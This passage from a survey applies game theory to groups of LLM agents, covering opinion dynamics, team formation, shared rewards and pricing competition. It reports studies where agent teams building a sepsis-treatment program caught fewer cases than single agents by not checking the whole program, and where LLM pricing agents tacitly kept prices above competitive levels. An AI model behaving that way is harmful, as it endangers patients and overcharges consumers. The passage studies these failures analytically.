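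All-LLM groups were about half as polarised as all-numerical ones, measured by the variance of their statements, but their price of anarchy was about five times as high. The share of the cost that came from agents departing from their own views, which Jiang and colleagues call conformity, rose from 16% in all-numerical groups to 44% in all-LLM ones. The first six LLM agents added to an all-numerical group accounted for 42% of the gap between the two pure populations, while replacing up to 19 of the 50 agents in an all-LLM group with numerical ones made no significant difference.

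The LLM agents are less polarised than the numerical agents but disagree more with their neighbours. Numerical agents form tight camps, so the group is divided but each agent's neighbours mostly agree with it. An LLM agent also links to peers near its private view, but may then state a different opinion. If its private view is −0.8, its neighbours state −0.7 and it states −0.2, it is penalised for a gap of 0.5 with each neighbour and a gap of 0.6 with its own private view.

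Some of that cost follows from the lower polarisation alone. Jiang and colleagues prove that the conformity part of the total is at least

ρₘᵢₙKN(σₛ − σ_z)²,

where ρₘᵢₙ is the lowest stubbornness, N the number of agents, and σₛ and σ_z the standard deviations of private views and stated opinions. If statements bunch together more tightly than private views do, somebody must have moved.

Clusters of like-minded agents formed in every mixture and from every type of starting graph, though they were weaker among LLM agents. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the clusters come from the relinking rule and not from the starting graph. The design nearly guarantees that the starting graph won't matter, because the rule replaces every link after the first round. The statistical evidence is also uneven, because the three types of starting graph gave demonstrably equivalent prices of anarchy only in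 all-numerical groups. In the other mixtures, the differences were not significant, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a modest effect.

No run tested the first half directly by using a different relinking rule. *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties* (Gu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lets language models decide whom to link to. The models' reasons for relinking differed systematically, and changing the relinking strategy changed both polarisation and cohesion. LLM agents that choose their own neighbours might therefore cluster differently from Jiang's agents, which did not choose theirs.

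### Equilibrium among agents that do not minimise the cost

In this hybrid game's definition of equilibrium, a numerical agent must minimise its expected cost given what the others do, but an LLM agent meets the definition whatever its language model outputs. The usual condition, that no player could gain by changing only its own choice, therefore doesn't apply to LLM agents. In a group made up entirely of them, any behaviour counts as an equilibrium.

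Jiang and colleagues also present a convergence theorem from *Dynamics and Convergences for Markov Coevolutionary Opinion Formation Games* (2026), which treats the changing network as the state of a repeated game in which every action is a number. If all the players adjust their policies with a learning algorithm called optimistic gradient ascent, the theorem guarantees that play either comes close to a Nash equilibrium at some point or has bounded inefficiency on average. In the simulations, the numerical agents used the averaging formula instead, and Phi-4's parameters never changed, so the theorem can't be used to predict where these groups should end up.

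All 540 runs settled, meaning that the rate of relinking levelled off or the links began to repeat. The links stopped changing completely in only 18% of runs with only LLM agents and 12% of runs with only numerical agents. This is not surprising given the three-agent example, but it means that even the numerical groups were mostly near a stable pattern rather than at an exact equilibrium.

If the LLM agents' behaviour is not an equilibrium in the ordinary sense, "price of anarchy" is the wrong name for the ratio of 5.56. *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition* (2026), which deals with planning games, calls such a ratio an "optimization gap" when the outcome need not be a Nash equilibrium. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) introduces a separate "price of learning" for agents still learning to play a congestion game.

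The name is misleading here because it suggests that self-interest caused the waste, and that a planner could reduce it by making agents bear the costs they impose on others. The LLM agents in this experiment never saw the cost formula, their stubbornness or the number that represented their private view. Doubling the penalty for disagreement would raise their measured cost without changing what they wrote. The gap between 5.56 and 1.14 shows only how far their statements were from minimising this particular cost.

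The measure also excludes any waste from forming a bad network, because Jiang and colleagues compare each outcome with the best statements for the network that the agents had formed. It therefore differs from the quantity that Bhawalkar and colleagues bounded. The 9/8 limit for two-way links is a closer comparison. The all-numerical figure of 1.14 is slightly above that limit, which is possible because about 15% of the links ran one way.

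### Is a common yardstick enough?

The comparison can be defended if we drop the word "anarchy", because a cost function can score any behaviour, whether or not the agents care about the cost. Scoring both kinds of agent on one scale shows that a group can look moderate because its members have stopped stating their own views, which the usual measures of polarisation miss.

This defence is strongest when drift harms someone. If each agent posts on behalf of a person who holds the private view, drift is a real loss to that person, even if it is no loss to the agent, and a platform would want to know about it. In the experiment, though, the personas were invented and the stubbornness values were drawn at random, so no one was worse off. The scale also favours the numerical agents, because they are built to minimise the same cost that Jiang and colleagues use to judge both kinds of agent. It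 is therefore unsurprising that the LLM agents did worse, and the result is informative for how much worse they did and in which of the two components.

There is a cleaner way to measure the waste from self-interest in mixed groups. Bindel and colleagues showed that their 9/8 bound still holds when some participants have fixed opinions, provided the planner cannot change those opinions either. Jiang and colleagues could likewise hold the LLM agents' statements fixed and compute the ratio for the numerical agents only. They could then attribute the rest of the cost to the LLM agents' behaviour. *Beyond Equilibria* (2009) takes a similar approach to repeated auctions. Its guarantee holds even when some bidders behave arbitrarily, as long as they never overbid, but it counts only the bidders who learn from their mistakes.

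### Whether LLM agents have a private view

The yardstick also assumes that each agent has a fixed private view to return to. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues tested this in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), using networks of 30 agents that discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control. They fitted an equation in which an agent's next opinion is a weighted average of its current opinion, its starting opinion, its neighbours' opinions and one opinion shared by all agents running on the same model.

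The weight on an agent's starting opinion never exceeded 0.04, although the prompts kept repeating that opinion. The weight on the model's shared opinion ranged from 0.17 to 0.37. For Llama 3.1 on gun control, the fitted weights imply that an agent starting at −1 would end up at about 0.64 and one starting at 1 at about 0.87. Nearly all of that movement comes from the model's shared opinion, since the neighbours' weight was only 0.004.

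Other LLMs follow the theory more closely. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that groups of five agents reminded of their initial beliefs largely followed the Friedkin-Johnsen model when they ran on DeepSeek V3 or Qwen2.5, but not on Mistral Large. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) suggests that results differ because agents keep returning to an anchor, which is their initial opinion only in some model families. The Friedkin-Johnsen model fits only those families. In others, agents' opinions can move outside the group's initial range, which averaging cannot produce.

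None of these three studies shows whether Phi-4 has a strong leaning of its own. If it does, "conformity" is a misleading label, because the agents may have drifted towards Phi-4's default opinion rather than towards their neighbours. Jiang and colleagues report that the opinions of both kinds of agent moved towards the middle after the first exchange, with a variance of about 0.25. The variance then rose again to 0.60 among the numerical agents as they found like-minded neighbours, but only to 0.30 among the LLM agents. Both explanations fit this pattern, and running the same LLM agents without messages from neighbours would help separate them.

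### One scorer and one small model

The numerical agents' opinions are exact, while the LLM agents' opinions are estimated from their text by the scoring model. On 120 texts kept out of its training, the model's scores correlated with the target ratings at 0.82, leaving about a third of the variation unexplained. These errors inflate only the LLM agents' costs.

In a well-sorted network, small scoring errors have large effects. Fifty agents spread evenly over a scale two units long would have neighbours within about 0.1 of their own view. Suppose an agent's private view is 0.5 and its neighbours state 0.4, 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6. If it states exactly 0.5, its penalty is 0.025. If the scorer rates the same text 0.6 and the agent's stubbornness is 0.5, the penalty is 0.1, four times as much.

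The opening texts are another source of error. Phi-4 wrote each one from a persona and a keyword that indicated only which of five opinion bands the agent's private view fell in, so agents with private views of −0.2 and 0.2 had the same keyword. An agent that repeated its opening text exactly would still incur a penalty for the difference between that text's score and the agent's assigned private view.

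Random scoring errors would normally spread the scores out, so they don't explain why the LLM groups were less polarised. A scorer that rates Phi-4's prose as milder than a Reddit comment could explain it. Jiang and colleagues could measure much of the effect of scoring errors by adding similar errors to the numerical agents' statements and checking how far their ratio rises above 1.14. Until someone runs this test, the direction of the result is more believable than the factor of five.

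Giving one model fifty personas also does not replace using a variety of models. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) ran 2,560 simulations in which 48 agents judged medical statements. Giving agents different social roles changed how individuals revised their beliefs but had little effect on how much the group agreed. Replacing some agents' model with versions trained for particular fields had a large effect on group agreement. Jiang and colleagues list their use of one model and one prompt as a limitation and plan to test others.

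The number of neighbours was also fixed at five throughout. *Bounding the inefficiency of compromise in opinion formation* (Caragiannis, Kanellopoulos and Voudouris, 2017) found that inefficiency in related games of compromise depends strongly on that number. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues for routinely varying such design choices, and its echo-chamber test varies five of them, including how many posts an agent sees and how much it remembers.

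### Measuring the response instead of assuming a cost

Predicting what a group of LLM agents will do does not require assuming that they minimise anything. Flint and colleagues predicted the outcome of naming games from a single agent's measured responses, and *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) did the same for the spread of political posts. Baumann and Starnini's agents ran on a small Mistral model and decided whether to share a post after learning how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. The researchers prompted the model 200 times with each combination of post, followed accounts and sharers, then used the resulting sharing probabilities to predict how far posts would spread among 1,000 agents.

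The predictions largely matched full simulations, including the number of initial sharers needed for a post to spread widely. They failed when based only on the fraction of accounts that had shared the post. An agent that saw 2 of 10 accounts share a post shared it with a probability of at most 0.01, whereas one that saw 20 of 100 share it, the same fraction, did so with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post.

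The same approach could replace the assumed behaviour of LLM agents in an opinion game, with the cost formula used only to evaluate the outcome. It would take more measurements, because an opinion can fall anywhere on a scale and an agent's reply depends on the arguments it reads. The networks in the sharing experiment were fixed, so if LLM agents chose their own neighbours, a modeller would also have to measure how they choose them.

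## Joining a team and working for a shared reward

In the opinion games, an agent linked to peers with similar views without needing their consent. A team is different because a newcomer shares in the team's earnings, so the existing members may gain or lose when it joins. Each member also has to decide how hard to work for a reward that it splits with the others.

### Three kinds of stability

Suppose agents A, B and C can answer questions alone, in a pair or all together. An agent earns 1 alone, 3 in a pair and 2 in the trio, where coordination eats up much of what the third member adds. Games like this, in which an agent cares only about who is in its own team, are called hedonic games. A division of the agents into teams is

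- *Nash-stable* if no agent would gain by moving to another team or going off alone, whether or not the new teammates want it;
- *individually stable* if no agent would gain by a move that leaves every member of the team it joins at least as well off;
- *core-stable* if no group of agents could form a new team in which all of them earn more.

| Division | Total payoff | Nash-stable | Individually stable | Core-stable |
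|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alone | 3 | No | No | No |
| A pair and a single | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| All together | 6 | Yes | Yes | No |

If A and B are a pair, C would gain by joining them, since its payoff would rise from 1 to 2. A and B would each drop from 3 to 2 and would refuse if they could. If all three are together, no agent would gain by leaving alone, but any two would gain by leaving together. Nash stability suits a system that agents can enter freely, and individual stability suits one where members must agree to admit a newcomer.

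### Six language models choosing teams

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies these ideas to agents with different skills. Each agent has three scores between 0 and 1, for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A team's value is the average of the highest score any member has in each skill, minus a coordination penalty of 0.15k^1.3 for a team of k members. The members split this value equally.

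A Nash-stable division may not exist in such a game. Guo and colleagues give the example of a strong agent with a score of 1 in a single skill and a weak one with 0.4. Alone they earn 0.85 and 0.25, and together they earn 0.32 each. The weak agent therefore joins the strong one, the strong one leaves, and the weak one follows again. If the strong agent could refuse the weak one, they would stay apart, and that division is individually stable.

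Guo and colleagues rule out such chases by assuming *potential alignment*, meaning that any move that benefits the mover also raises the total value of all the teams. The weak agent's move breaks this condition because it lowers the total from 1.10 to 0.63. When the condition holds, every move raises the total, so the agents can never return to an earlier division. Since there are finitely many divisions, they eventually reach one where nobody wants to move. Checking that nobody wants to move is also easy, since it only requires comparing each agent's team with the others it could join.

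Under the convergence theorem, n agents that move one at a time reach a Nash-stable division within a number of rounds proportional to n²Δ/δ, where Δ is the range of team values and δ is the smallest gap between two payoffs an agent might compare. The theorem also requires agents' errors to be smaller than δ/2. Guo and colleagues put δ/2 at about 0.04 and the models' errors at 0.14 to 0.22, so the theorem doesn't cover the models they tested. The true δ is even smaller than their estimate implies, because by the listed skill scores the first GPT-4 agent would earn 0.190 with one Claude agent and 0.185 with the other.

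The experiment used two agents from each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. In every round, each agent received a question and said whether it would rather stay in its team or switch, and one agent moved. An episode ended when nobody wanted to move or after 30 rounds. The best prompt, Coalition-of-Thought, had the agent list both teams' skills, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate performance, weigh the coordination overhead and state a preference. The table gives the results for 400 episodes with each prompt.

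| Prompt | Same preference when asked again | Stable episodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 64% | 41.8% | 72% |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 74% | 58.4% | 75% |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 79% | 62.7% | 77% |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 86% | 73.2% | 81% |

With Coalition-of-Thought, stability fell from 82.3% for four agents to 57.2% for ten. Guo and colleagues conclude that stable teams depend more on consistent preferences than on correct ones.

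"Stable" here means only that the models said they would stay. By the payoff formula, each of the six agents earns between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, at most 0.19 in any pair, and even less in larger teams. The only Nash-stable division is therefore six teams of one. But episodes ended with 2.8 teams on average, so at most 36% of them can have ended with everyone alone. Many of the "stable" episodes must have ended in divisions where every agent in a team of two or more would have earned more alone.

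The prompt asked agents to make their own estimates of performance and overhead, and they evidently gave more weight to having teammates than the formula does. The experiment is good evidence that a structured prompt makes models more consistent about which team they prefer, but not that they find the equilibrium of the game the theorems describe.

### Paying for links

Teams also have to decide who talks to whom. In *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026), a planner chooses both the team's members and the links between them. It subtracts a price for each active agent and each link from the value of the team's work. Five agents need ten links if they all talk to one another, but only four if one of them coordinates and the others talk only to that agent.

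Eslami simulated choosing team members from eight artificial agents, without using language models. A simple rule added the most useful agent at each step and stopped when the next one would cost more than it contributed. The rule used about two agents per task and achieved 99.5% of the best possible value. Activating all eight achieved 38.8%, because prices and duplicated work subtracted 0.56 on a scale where perfect work is worth less than 1. The rule achieved only 66% of the best value when some pairs of agents were worth more together than separately, because it evaluates agents one at a time. The simulation put no price on individual links, and Eslami leaves choosing members and links jointly to future work.

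If the agents choose their own links, the corresponding idea of stability is *pairwise stability*, which Matthew Jackson and Asher Wolinsky introduced in 1996. A network is pairwise stable if no agent would gain by cutting one of its links and no two unlinked agents would both gain by adding one. A link needs the consent of both agents, so either can cut it alone.

Suppose a direct link is worth 3 to each side, a connection through one intermediary is worth 2, and each link costs each side 3.5. In the line A–B–C, the agents at the ends earn 3 + 2 − 3.5 = 1.5 each, while B earns 6 − 7 = −1. B therefore cuts a link, and the remaining pair then has no reason to keep theirs. The only pairwise-stable network is the empty one, even though the line would give the group a total of 2. B bears the cost of connecting A to C and gets nothing for it, so a payment of 0.75 from each of them would be enough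 for B to keep both links.

Pairwise stability is a weak test. *The Calculation and Simulation of the Price of Anarchy* (2011) notes that it ignores larger groups that might change several links at once. *Network Data* (2019) calls it myopic because agents don't consider how others will respond to a new link.

Researchers have let LLM agents choose their own connections. *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024) tested whether models favour popular partners, friends of friends and partners like themselves, and compared their choices with human friendship, telephone and workplace networks. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), 32 of 37 measures of behaviour and network structure were stable across ten simulated worlds, but the networks depended on the model. Agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash or GLM-4.5-Air made more connections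 and kept more lasting partners than agents running on a Qwen model. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) comes closer to the theory by adding to public-goods games a stage in which agents choose which connections to add or remove.

To test whether a network is pairwise stable, an experimenter would have to attach a payoff to each link, then check whether any agent would do better without one of its links and whether any unlinked pair would both do better if they were linked. The network's density and the size of its cliques aren't enough to determine this.

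### Why a team member holds back

Now suppose the team is fixed. Four agents have 10 units of effort each and can put any amount into a shared project. The project multiplies the total by 1.6 and divides the result equally, so each unit returns 1.6/4 = 0.4 to the agent that gave it.

| Choices | A contributor ends with | A non-contributor ends with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four give 10 | 16 | – | 64 |
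| Three give 10, one gives 0 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| Nobody gives | – | 10 | 40 |

An agent that withholds its 10 units keeps all 10 but loses the 4 it would have received back from the project, so it gains 6 whatever the others do. The only equilibrium is for every agent to give nothing. The price of anarchy, which is the best possible total payoff divided by the total at equilibrium, is 64/40 = 1.6. To change this equilibrium, a designer has to make each contributed unit worth more than 1 to the agent that gives it.

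Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, do so with a game called MAC-SPGG, short for Multi-Agent Cooperation Sequential Public Goods Game. The agents work on a task in turn, and each sees either the previous agent's output or all the earlier ones. Agent i's reward is

Rᵢ = −ℓᵢ + (ρ/n)·C − P·[C < B] + γ·cᵢ·C/B.

Here ℓᵢ is the cost of the agent's work, cᵢ is the quality score of its output, and C is the score of the final answer, which the last of the n agents writes. The second term is the agent's share of the group's reward, and ρ sets the size of that reward. The third is a penalty P that applies only if the final score falls below a threshold B. The last term, which is new, is a bonus scaled by γ that grows with both the agent's score and the group's.

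The team of four shows why the order of play matters. Suppose there is no penalty, C is total contributions, γ is 1 and B is 20. If all four agents choose at once, giving nothing is still an equilibrium, because an agent that gave 10 by itself would get back 4 from the project and 5 from the bonus, for a loss of 1.

If they choose in turn, the last agent does best to give all 10 units whenever the others have given more than 2 in total. The third agent can foresee this, so it gives 10 even if nobody has given anything yet, because the fourth will then give 10 too and the third will gain 8 + 10 − 10 = 8. The same reasoning leads the second and first agents to give everything. This outcome is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, meaning each agent's plan is a best response from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches.

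The bonuses total 20 per agent, or 80 in all, but the project produces only 64. That doesn't matter in training, where a reward is only a number, but a company that paid its agents' owners this way would lose money.

Liang and colleagues prove that if ρ, γ and P are large enough, their game has a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium in which every agent contributes and the task succeeds. One condition is that ρ/n, an agent's share of each extra point of the group's score, must exceed the cost of producing a point. In the team of four, this would mean a multiplier above 4, and then nobody would want to free-ride even without a bonus. The bonus then matters only for the earlier agents, whose work counts only through what the last agent makes of it. The proof also assumes that a language model always produces an answer of at least some minimum quality, so the result that every agent contributes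 is partly assumed.

Liang and colleagues used three small models in their experiments, SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen3 (8 billion). Each model had a separate controller that took in the task, the agent's position in the order and its past performance, and chose settings to guide the model's output. They trained the controllers on the reward above using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on three standard tests.

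| System | Code (HumanEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, given examples | 72.6 | 70 | 92 |
| Majority vote | – | 71 | 84 |
| Debate | – | 66 | 86 |
| MAC-SPGG, seeing the previous output | 67.1 | 75 | 95 |
| MAC-SPGG, seeing all earlier outputs | 73.8 | 69 | 93 |

The trained team beat the best single model on each test, but by only one to five points. On mathematics it did so under both viewing rules, but on code and knowledge only under the better one. Letting the agents see more helped on code but hurt on mathematics and knowledge, whereas in the public-goods experiment with ten agents, seeing more of the others lowered contributions. The order of the agents made a larger difference than how much they saw. When the smallest model went last, scores fell to 44–56 on knowledge and 61–72 on mathematics.

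Turning the whole mechanism off lowered the mathematics score by 14 to 21 points. That comparison can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the rest of the mechanism, and training the same controllers on the group's score alone might have worked just as well. The scores also don't show that the untrained agents were saving effort at one another's expense, since they might have been bad at building on each other's answers.

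### Paying agents for what they add

A bonus for quality still leaves open how to divide a reward that no agent could have earned alone. Lloyd Shapley's answer, from 1953, was to imagine the agents joining the team one at a time, record how much each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order. In symbols, agent i receives

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(Sᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ)],

where v is the value a team can produce and Sᵢ is the set of agents that arrived before i.

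*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an escape room. One agent must pull a lever, which loses it 1, so that another can go through a door and collect 10. Neither can produce anything alone, but together they produce 9. Whichever agent joins second adds all 9, so each agent's Shapley value is 4.5. The agent that went through the door therefore keeps 4.5 and gives 5.5 to the one that pulled the lever, which also ends with 4.5 after its loss of 1.

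If a second lever-puller joins the team, there are six possible orders of arrival. In four of them, the agent at the door arrives after at least one lever-puller and adds 9. In the other two, the agent at the door arrives first, and the next lever-puller to arrive adds 9. The agent at the door therefore receives 6 and each lever-puller receives 1.5, although only one lever-puller is needed.

This division may be fair, but it isn't core-stable, because the agent at the door and one lever-puller receive 7.5 between them and could leave together and share 9. A classical theorem places the Shapley division in the core when each agent adds more to a larger team than to a smaller one. Eslami explains that the division can fall outside the core because agents with overlapping skills usually add less to the larger team.

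In Shapley-Coop, agents negotiate payments before and after a task. Beforehand, each agent considers whether its planned action would help or harm the others and asks for or offers compensation accordingly. Afterwards, the agents estimate what each of them contributed and bargain over how to split the reward. Because the contributions are estimated by language models, the result only approximates the Shapley value.

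Hua and colleagues tested Shapley-Coop in a game where four heroes have ten turns to defeat a monster. A hero earns 2 points for attacking and only 0.5 for healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attacks, but the team needs all three actions. With ordinary negotiation, the heroes mostly attacked or healed. In three runs at the easiest level, they did between 1,224 and 1,602 points of damage, short of the 2,000 they needed. With Shapley-Coop, they took turns drawing the monster's attacks and did more than 2,000 points of damage in all three runs.

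Results were less tidy in a simulated software company, where Hua and colleagues compared each role's negotiated share of the reward with an estimate of its contribution based on code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. On one project, the chief technology officer and the programmer each received 25%, although the officer did an estimated 5 to 12% of the work and the programmer did 31 to 47%. One possible reason is that negotiation can reward an agent for arguing well.

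### Teams that check less

Most practical teams of LLM agents have no such payments. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found across 12 tasks that a team could behave less ethically than one agent running on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

In the main experiment, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to meet both goals. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The safety score was the share of cases caught.

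The ordinary team had a project manager and eight coders, all copies of one Claude model. The manager split the work into eight modules, and the coders could not message one another. The team's safety score was lower than a single agent's by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, by about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and by only 1 to 5 points with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points.

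Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the team was organised. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points. The middle column shows the share of the sepsis gain statistically explained by whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Sepsis: gain | Sepsis: share accounted for | News: gain |
|---|---|---|---|
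| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, adding a lead closed the average gap. On the news task, a lead alone made no significant difference, and combining a lead with a written safety specification was the most reliable choice. The group chat had inconsistent effects. On the sepsis task, it raised the score by 54 points with Mythos Preview and lowered it by 3 with Opus 4.6. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help either.

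Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often than single agents did, and were less likely to try to fix harm when they noticed it. These behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task but only 16% in the news task. Both figures are statistical associations, because the researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed which agents tested the program or tried to fix harm.

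### Is this free-riding?

The pattern looks like free-riding, which the *volunteer's dilemma* would produce. In this game, one volunteer is enough to prevent a harm that affects everyone. Suppose an agent loses 1 by checking the program, and each agent loses 5 if a fault goes undetected. An agent working alone always checks. With eight agents, there is an equilibrium in which each skips the check with probability q, where 5q⁷ = 1, so the expected loss from skipping equals the loss from checking. This gives q ≈ 0.79, and the chance that nobody checks is q⁸, or about 16%. Naming a lead would solve the problem by moving the team to another equilibrium, in which one known agent always checks.

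But the model assumes that agents want to avoid the effort of checking, and nobody paid these agents for effort or charged them for it, so a selfish agent had no reason to skip the check. Srinivasan and colleagues offer a simpler account, in which agents stay within their assigned tasks because they were trained to follow instructions closely. The manager had assigned eight modules, and none of them covered the safety of the whole program. On this account, a lead helps because checking the whole program becomes somebody's task.

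That account doesn't explain why another version of the team didn't reliably close the gap. In that version, every coder's prompt made it personally responsible for the safety of the whole program and told it to fix any problem it saw, in any module. If narrow assignments were the only obstacle, this should have worked about as well as naming a lead. The coders may have relied on one another to do the checking, which would be diffusion of responsibility without any saving of effort. Training may also have given the models a habit of stopping early that acts like an aversion to effort, though the experiment didn't measure one.

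The two explanations call for different remedies. A bonus like the one in MAC-SPGG can work on agents that have been trained on it or told to maximise it, but it gives an agent that is only following its assignment no reason to look beyond that assignment. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by giving each coder a budget, letting it keep whatever it doesn't spend, and charging it for every test of the whole program. If the price varied while the assignments stayed the same, free-riders would test less as the price rose, whereas agents that were only following their assignments would hardly change how often they tested.

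## Competition over prices, quantities and network capacity

Customers benefit when sellers compete rather than cooperate. Economists model competition among a few sellers with two standard games. In *Cournot competition*, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. In *Bertrand competition*, each firm chooses a price, and customers decide how much to buy from each firm. LLM agents playing these games have often kept prices above the competitive level, usually without being told to collude.

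### Why collusion needs repetition

Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 10 per unit, and the price is 100 minus their total output. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, the first earns

π₁ = (100 − q₁ − q₂ − 10)·q₁ = (90 − q₁ − q₂)·q₁.

Firm 1's best response is q₁ = (90 − q₂)/2, and firm 2's is q₂ = (90 − q₁)/2. Both conditions hold when each firm produces 30 units, which is the Nash equilibrium. A single owner of both firms would produce 45 units in total, so colluding firms produce 22.5 each.

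| Outputs | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 (equilibrium) | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| 22.5 and 22.5 (collusion) | 55 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 |
| 33.75 and 22.5 (firm 1 cheats) | 43.75 | 1,139 | 759 |

Collusion raises the firms' combined profit by 225 and lowers consumer surplus by 787.5. Consumer surplus is the difference between what customers are willing to pay and what they do pay.

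If the firms meet only once, collusion fails. A firm whose rival produces 22.5 does best to produce 33.75, and one that expects its rival to cheat also does better by producing more than 22.5. Repetition changes this because a firm can punish tomorrow what its rival does today. Suppose each firm produces 22.5 until somebody cheats, then 30 for ever after, a strategy called a *grim trigger*. Cheating gains a firm 126.6 once and loses it 112.5 in every later round. If a firm values a unit of profit next round at δ times a unit now, it will not cheat as long as

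126.6 ≤ 112.5·δ/(1 − δ),

which means a δ of at least 0.53. If its rival notices cheating only half the time, the threshold rises to 0.69. A known final round is also a problem. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both firms cheat there, which leaves nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the start.

In Bertrand competition with identical products, a firm can take the whole market by slightly undercutting any price above the cost of 10, so even two firms end up charging cost. If the products differ a little, a cheaper rival takes only some of the customers and the equilibrium price is above cost. Prices are then strategic complements, so the best reply to a price cut is a smaller cut. Cournot outputs are strategic substitutes, so the best reply to a rival's expansion is to produce less. An agent that answers a price cut with a price cut may therefore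 just be competing, while one that answers an expansion by expanding is giving up profit to punish its rival.

### Two language models setting prices

Most later pricing experiments build on *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). In its experiment, two GPT-4 agents sold similar products for 300 periods. Each received both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, along with its own sales and profits. The agents were not told how demand worked and could not exchange messages, but each could write notes for its own use in the next period.

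Every prompt told the agent to maximise long-run profit. A "cautious" version also told it not to take actions that undermine profitability. An "undercutting" version suggested trying risky or aggressive prices and pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales.

With a unit cost of 1, the equilibrium price for a single period was about 1.47, and the price that would maximise joint profit was about 1.93. Over the last 50 periods, prices were above the equilibrium under both prompts. They averaged 1.69 with the undercutting prompt and were higher with the cautious one, sometimes above 1.93. When Fish and colleagues repeated the cautious condition in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, prices averaged 1.79. By the experiment's demand formula, a seller that cut its price from 1.79 to about 1.61 while its rival stayed at 1.79 would have earned 11% more profit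 that period.

Fear of a price war seems to be part of the reason. Agents wrote about avoiding one in their notes, more often under the cautious prompt. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the games to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with one of the sentences and had it choose again. Sentences about avoiding a price war raised its price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both tests also erased the agent's other notes, so the opposite results suggest that the meaning of the sentences caused the difference. Both effects are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the equilibrium and monopoly prices.

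Whether agents set high prices can depend on the prompt. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices were above the equilibrium in 76% of runs with the cautious prompt, but the average price with the undercutting prompt was below it.

Patience also affects prices as the repeated game predicts, at least when the prompt makes the time horizon explicit. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) told agents based on DeepSeek-R1 to maximise profit over longer or shorter horizons. Two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price, a mixed pair charged 10% more than it, and two short-sighted agents charged roughly the competitive price. In theory, whether collusion survives depends on the less patient firm, because its partner's patience does not stop it from cheating.

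Fish and colleagues found no such effect when they told agents that it is always better to receive profit sooner than later. The average price was still 1.69. But that instruction doesn't specify how much to discount the future, and in the Cournot example any δ above 0.53 would still support collusion.

### Bidding for network capacity

Buyers can collude too, by holding down what they pay. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied this in a Cournot game and in a game where users bid for a share of a network link. In the bidding game, each user pays its bid and receives a share of the capacity equal to its share of all the bids. If two users each value the whole link at 2, user 1's payoff is

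2x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁,

where x₁ and x₂ are the bids. In equilibrium both bid 0.5, so each gets half the link and a payoff of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half, but the payoff is 0.9.

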